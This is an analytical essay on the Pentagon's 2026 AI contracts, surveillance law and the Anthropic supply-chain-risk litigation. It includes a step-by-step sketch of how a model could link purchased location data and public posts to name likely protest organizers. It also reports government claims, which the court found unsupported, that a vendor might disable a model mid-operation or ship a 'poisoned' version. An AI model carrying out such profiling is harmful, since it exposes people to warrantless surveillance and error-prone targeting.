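OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The published contract language is looser, allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", though not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require human control of each attack, the weapons restriction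 may rule out very little.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so that later changes can't loosen the limits. But in the published text, only Directive 3000.09 has a date. The company also points out that its models run only in the cloud, so the military can't install them on a drone. That is an obstacle to one kind of autonomous weapon, but it doesn't stop a model on a server from proposing targets to people.

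The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, after a public backlash, the parties added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". The Pentagon said it understood this to prohibit deliberate tracking, including with commercially bought personal data. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

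Tillipman found two weak points in the addition. It opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which she reads as leaving the interpretation to the Pentagon, and "intentionally" may exempt information about Americans that turns up during some other task. The first point matters because agencies regard buying Americans' data as lawful. If the clause bans tracking people with such data anyway, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the kind of limit beyond existing law that Michael had called undemocratic in February. If it only repeats the law, it adds almost nothing. Most of the contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right.

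OpenAI's technical controls may matter more than its wording. The company says it runs the filters around its models, can update them, and has cleared staff who help oversee the models' use. Tillipman suggests that the government preferred OpenAI's terms partly because they removed the risk of a vendor disabling a system mid-operation. The later court record suggests the opposite. Anthropic had firmer wording but no means of stopping a particular use, whereas OpenAI says it can block one. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would not tolerate a block on a use it considers lawful.

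In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They were to deploy their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The deals ended the department's dependence on a single frontier model on those networks. The phrase "lawful operational use" leaves open what counts as mass domestic surveillance, which Patel considers the central question.

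### Why the government can buy what it could not demand

Patel starts her two July articles with commercial data. For decades, courts held that people lose most Fourth Amendment protection for records they leave with a bank or phone company. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018, holding that the government needs a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over seven days of location history. In June 2026, *Chatrie v. United States* extended that reasoning to short periods as well, because even a single trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

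Both rulings concern compelled disclosure. As Patel explains in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, agencies hold that they don't need a warrant to buy similar data from a willing broker. The Pentagon admits to buying such data but hasn't said how much. In 2020, reporters found that Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide.

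The scale of the purchases doesn't show how often anyone searches the data for Americans. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to query US phone location data. The number is small, but it covers only one agency and predates current AI models.

Older software could already link purchased records when they shared a name or phone number. According to Patel, language models can also identify people from the content and style of their writing. In studies she cites, the models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and inferred political views from text that didn't state them. They can also work directly on messy material such as transcripts and posts, which analysts once had to sort first.

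Suppose a defense agency buys a month of location records from a weather app. The records include a code for each phone but no names.

1. An analyst selects the 4,000 phones that were in a city square during a two-hour protest.
2. Software finds where each phone spends the night and the working day, and a purchased address file supplies likely names.
3. A model reads public posts and local newsletters, and links some anonymous accounts to people on the list.
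4. The analyst asks who is likely to organize the next protest, and the model returns names with reasons.

Older tools could handle the first two steps, but the model makes the last two practical for everyone in the square. If the agency had forced a company to hand over location histories for the same two hours, it would have needed a warrant under *Chatrie*. The agency would still need a defense-related purpose, but Patel warns that an alleged link to a foreign group might be enough, since the administration has designated supposed antifa affiliates in Europe as terrorists.

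The answers could also be badly wrong. If 40 of the 4,000 people are organizers and the model judges each person correctly 90 percent of the time, it will flag 36 organizers and 396 others, so only one in twelve flagged people will be an organizer. Patel fears that analysts would trust such a list too readily, especially if they expect more blame for ignoring a warning than for acting on a false one.

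Under a bare "any lawful use" clause, the vendor would have grounds to object only if the search broke the law. OpenAI's amended terms appear to forbid the search, although an official might say the real target was a foreign network and the Americans came up incidentally. Even Anthropic's limit would leave room to argue over whether a search covering 4,000 people is "mass" surveillance.

### Americans in foreign intelligence data

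Patel's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, in Just Security, covers data that the government collects itself. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, to target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The program had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. When an American writes to one of them, the NSA can collect that message too. A special court approves the program's procedures but doesn't choose the targets. Executive Order 12333 goes further and permits bulk collection overseas without specific targets or judicial review. Under one such program, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

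The government relies on internal rules to protect the Americans whose messages it picks up. Agencies must generally delete unreviewed information about these Americans after five years, unless a senior official finds in writing that it has intelligence value. Patel argues that a model could write such justifications faster than any official could seriously check them. Agencies also replace Americans' names with labels in reports, and an analyst who wants a name must file a request. A model might work out the name from context without anyone filing a request.

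Her strongest point is that analysts can use a model to find Americans without running the kind of search that Section 702 specially restricts. Those restrictions apply when an analyst types in an American's name, email address or other identifier, and the system records the term. But an analyst can instead ask a model who is organizing a protest, and the answer can identify an American. Agencies could partly fix this by recording the names a model returns as well as the words an analyst types. Patel wants Congress to make agencies show that the rules on deletion, masking and searches still work when they use these models.

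Defenders of Section 702 think critics exaggerate its reach. A Lawfare article opposing a warrant requirement notes that the FBI receives data on only about 10,700 of the foreign targets, or 3 percent. This is a good answer to claims about FBI searches but a weaker one to Patel, because the NSA and other intelligence agencies analyze the data on the rest. Patel shows what models could do and how loose the rules are, but she has no documented instance of the Pentagon using a language model this way, and secrecy makes it hard to know whether there is one.

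### The questions for Congress

In *Claude and the Constitution*, published in Just Security on March 27, 2026, Goodman and Weissmann, a former FBI general counsel, listed questions they wanted Congress to investigate. Section 702 was then due to expire on April 20. Both consider the law an indispensable tool, so their questions are not an argument for letting it lapse.

Some of the questions are factual, and officials could readily answer them, in a classified setting if necessary. They include whether the surveillance court has received a full description of the AI systems in the Section 702 program, how often defense personnel have searched US phone locations since 2021, and whether the Pentagon plans to use AI to collect information about Americans as well as to analyze it. Others concern the government's reading of the law, including whether information about "antifa" serves a foreign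 intelligence purpose, and what "unconstrained" and "intentionally" mean in OpenAI's contract. Another is why the military needs to surveil Americans at all, given its narrow role at home. Michael made a similar point to Pirate Wires, calling mass surveillance "not our business", and if that is so, a written ban would restrict the Pentagon very little.

Congress neither renewed Section 702 for the long term nor reformed it. It moved the deadline to April 30 and then to June 12. A procedural vote on an extension failed in the Senate on June 5, when seven Republicans joined Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*. The House rejected a short extension on June 11, and the law lapsed. The fight was mainly about warrants and Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, as temporary head of the intelligence community,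 rather than about AI.

Section 702 has lapsed, but collection can continue under existing court orders until March 17, 2027, as Sledge (2026) reported on November 20 in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were then pushing to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to do it through the annual defense bill. Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. The lapse doesn't affect commercial purchases or collection under Executive Order 12333, so the search in the worked example would be just as available without Section 702.

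### Law or contract

Michael is right that elected officials should set the limits on surveillance, and an army's rules shouldn't depend on which model a soldier uses. But he assumes that Congress has set those limits, and it hasn't done so for purchased data. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up. Congress's authority also doesn't oblige a company to sell without conditions, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else, as Amodei acknowledged.

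Tillipman agrees that contracts are the wrong place for these decisions, but she wants Congress and the courts to step in. She doesn't think "any lawful use" solves the problem. A contract binds only the parties, who can change it in private. If the government breaks the terms, the vendor usually gets a remedy long afterward. Many of these deals appear to be "other transactions", under which a vendor has only the remedies it negotiated.

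The best argument for contracts is that the parties can change them when Congress doesn't act. OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on commercial data within days, while the House bill had been stalled since 2024. But this protection lasts only while the vendor has something the government can't get elsewhere. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." Eight companies are on the classified networks, so if one model refuses a request, officials can try another, whereas a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

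## The designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

Hegseth had set Anthropic a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026. At 3:47 that afternoon, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate the company a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security" and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

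Between them, they had announced a government-wide ban, a designation, and a boycott that extended to companies' private dealings. The formal paperwork that followed covered only the designation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, dated his four-page risk memo Monday, March 2, the next business day. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and a letter dated the same day reached Anthropic on March 4. The news became public on March 5, which some accounts give as the date of the notice. That day, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems.

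The letter cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), which lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from certain sensitive purchases. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that Hegseth also relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress set up different routes for challenging the two kinds of decision.

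### What Section 3252 allows

Just Security co-editor Tess Bridgeman wrote *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* before the formal notice, when Hegseth had not said which law he was using. She presumed he meant Section 3252 and thought he was very unlikely to satisfy it. That section defines the risk as one that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on the system or degrade it. Both sides said the talks with Anthropic had broken down over terms of use.

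Bridgeman also argued that Hegseth undermined his own claim by planning to keep Claude in military systems for up to six months. This is weaker evidence, since an agency that depends on a risky product may need time to replace it.

Even a valid designation has limited effects, because Section 3252 gives the secretary only three powers:

- to exclude a company that fails to meet qualification standards for a covered purchase;
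- to exclude a company that fails to get an acceptable rating for supply chain risk when the Pentagon evaluates bids;
- to direct a contractor to leave a particular company out of consideration for a subcontract.

The powers apply only to national security systems and the parts and software in them. Such systems are information systems used for intelligence, cryptology, command and control, or weapons, or that are otherwise critical to a military or intelligence mission. Congress excluded routine administrative software, such as payroll, finance and personnel systems.

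Bridgeman contrasts this with Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019, which concerns equipment from certain Chinese telecommunications companies. Part B bars the government from doing business with any company that uses the equipment, even if the use is unrelated to government work. Congress passed a law when it wanted to control what contractors do in their own operations.

Suppose a contractor uses Claude in the software of a missile system it sells to the Army, in its personnel office for payroll, and in its commercial division to answer questions from airline passengers.

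| Use of Claude | Section 3252 | Hegseth's post | A rule like Section 889 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile system | The Pentagon can exclude Claude | Forbidden | The contractor must stop or lose federal business |
| Company payroll | Unaffected | Forbidden | The contractor must stop or lose federal business |
| Commercial work | Unaffected | Forbidden | The contractor must stop or lose federal business |

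An engineer who uses Claude to help write the missile's code is a harder case. The Pentagon's regulations cover technology bought for inclusion in a covered system and exclude equipment a contractor acquires incidentally. But they can cover a tool that the contract requires the contractor to use, so the answer may depend on the contract.

Bridgeman's main point was that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the boycott, and the government later conceded this in court. The government asked the judge to assume that he could not have meant what he wrote. She declined, partly because he had never withdrawn the order and because the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by giving future contracts to other companies.

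### Punishment without trial

Just Security's *The War on Anthropic*, by Harold Koh, a Yale law professor and former State Department legal adviser, and his co-authors, goes further. It argues that Hegseth exceeded his authority under both statutes and skipped the legally required neutral assessment, interagency review, notice to the company and notification to Congress. It also says the government had publicly designated only one company before, a Swiss firm with alleged Russian ties, in an order that covered only intelligence contracts.

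They also call the designation retaliation for speech. The government may reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but they argue that it may not use security powers to punish the company for the beliefs behind those terms, or press other companies to shun it. They compare the case with Trump's actions against law firms and universities, several of which had already won in court.

Koh and his co-authors overstated the complaint about process, since Hegseth did make a written determination and write to Congress. But the court record supports much of it. The statute requires the notice to Congress to discuss less intrusive measures, and none of the six identical letters Hegseth sent to congressional committees did. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Anthropic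 learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

Their most ambitious argument concerns bills of attainder, laws in which a legislature declares someone guilty and punishes them without a trial. The Constitution forbids both Congress and the states from passing them. They point out that even English kings needed Parliament's agreement to attaint a subject. They reason that the president cannot do alone what he and Congress cannot do together, and that Congress cannot delegate a power it lacks. They would find an attainder wherever the government singles out a target and punishes it without process.

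The bill of attainder argument is hard to square with the constitutional text, which forbids passing a "bill", something legislatures do. Federal appeals courts have generally held that the ban doesn't apply to executive action. Justice Hugo Black's opinion in a 1951 case about the attorney general's list of subversive groups could support the argument. He doubted that the framers had left the executive free to do what they forbade Congress to do, but he wrote only for himself.

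Agencies routinely single out companies, for example when they bar a fraudulent contractor from future work, so Hegseth's action resembles an attainder only because it lacked due process, which the Fifth Amendment already guarantees. The history of attainder explains why punishment by decree is dangerous, but it adds little that Anthropic needed to win. The company's California complaint had five counts, none based on attainder. Its closest claim, that Trump's ban exceeded his constitutional powers, failed.

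### How far judges should defer

Any challenge to the designation has to deal with judges' reluctance to question the executive on national security. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, published between the March injunction and the final judgment in August, starts from two Supreme Court decisions with different outcomes for the government. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries after asking only whether they were plausibly related to the stated security aim. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because that reason "seems to have been contrived". Neither decision settles how a judge should rule when an agency invokes national security and the record suggests another motive.

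The article proposes three questions:

1. Is the action an operational judgment or a legal sanction?
2. Does the security reason fit the consequence that the government imposed?
3. Does the record support the stated reason or contradict it?

Judges would defer to a decision not to use Claude in military systems, because officials know more about what those systems need. Judges would scrutinize a government-wide ban or pressure on third parties much more closely, and would reject a reason that didn't match the record.

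The main objection comes from *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Court warned judges against second-guessing decisions about security clearances. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in the census case that political opponents can always accuse an administration of bad faith. The article argues that *Egan* should still govern access to secrets, but that courts routinely compare an official's reason with the record. It also cites *Webster v. Doe*, which lets judges hear constitutional claims even where Congress has left a decision to an agency's discretion.

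This answer is convincing for the boycott, which has little to do with running a military system. The designation is harder to classify because excluding a supplier is both an operational choice and a penalty. The article treats the designation as punishment from the start, although the third question is meant to determine whether it was.

### The government's case

Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. He also wrote that AI models are opaque and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it was a good reason to refuse the contract, since a commander shouldn't need a vendor's permission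 during an operation. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

The government's account of the sabotage risk changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he no longer made that claim, and the government didn't answer Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't access a deployed model. The Pentagon then argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned". But the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, so the court found no emergency that would excuse acting without notice.

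On free speech, the government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract without speaking publicly. It noted that it had worked with Anthropic for years while the company was outspoken, and had kept negotiating after the company's public statements. It also asked for the most deferential review of its predictions about supply chains and called its procedural mistakes harmless.

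Its best evidence on speech is the timing of Hegseth's ultimatum. At a meeting on February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted them. But at the same meeting he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security. The two threats make more sense as bargaining pressure than as a judgment that Claude was dangerous.

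### Two courts, two answers

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the ban, the designation and the boycott. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed without seeking an emergency stay. The two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had ruled in the other case.

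Lin's final judgment on August 27 gave Anthropic nearly everything it had asked for. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and violated Section 3252, which she read much as Bridgeman had. Lin wrote that the statute is aimed at covert acts and that a company doesn't become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms. She relied on the census case to find that the official reasons appeared pretextual, as recommended in the deference article. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Anthropic on March 4, the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. The government had also later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work.

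*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed there on March 9, the same day it sued in California. On April 8, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's AI supply during a war.

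The panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. Section 3252 requires the risk to come from an adversary, but Section 4713 refers to a risk from "any person" and covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao took "manipulate" to mean skillfully operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. CCIA reports that they asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*".

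Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would limit the law to hostile acts carried out through deception, and she warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. The words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the definition favor her reading. A defender of the majority could reply that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But a usage policy doesn't change how software works, so even the broad reading applies better to limits trained into a model than to limits written into a contract.

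The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. As quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found "no causal connection" between the two. The Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025 and acted only when the contract talks failed. Lin had asked whether speech was a substantial motivating factor and then required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. She was also ruling on the ban and the boycott, which went well beyond ending a contract.

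The majority explains the ultimatum better than Lin does, but its finding of no connection at all is hard to accept. Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government also told Lin it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the danger.

Koh and his co-authors had called the First Amendment claim "cut-and-dry". Three judges have decided it, and only one agreed with them. A fourth, Henderson, did not rule on it because she thought the statute was enough to decide the case. Bridgeman's reading of Section 3252 has held up so far, but the Pentagon kept its designation of Anthropic under a law she had not discussed.

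### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20, while the request was still pending, that the court would grant it. The prediction was based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

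Lin's judgment against the government-wide ban, the boycott and the Section 3252 designation stands for now, while the Section 4713 designation remains in force. According to MeriTalk, that designation bars contractors from using Claude on defense contracts. The contractor in the example would have to remove Claude from the missile system but could keep using it for payroll and airline customers. Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, NSPM-11's provision on ending agreements may give the Pentagon another way to exclude the company.

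Many contractors may decide that keeping Claude at all isn't worth the trouble. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If enough of them stop, Hegseth will get much of the boycott that his lawyers conceded he had no authority to order.
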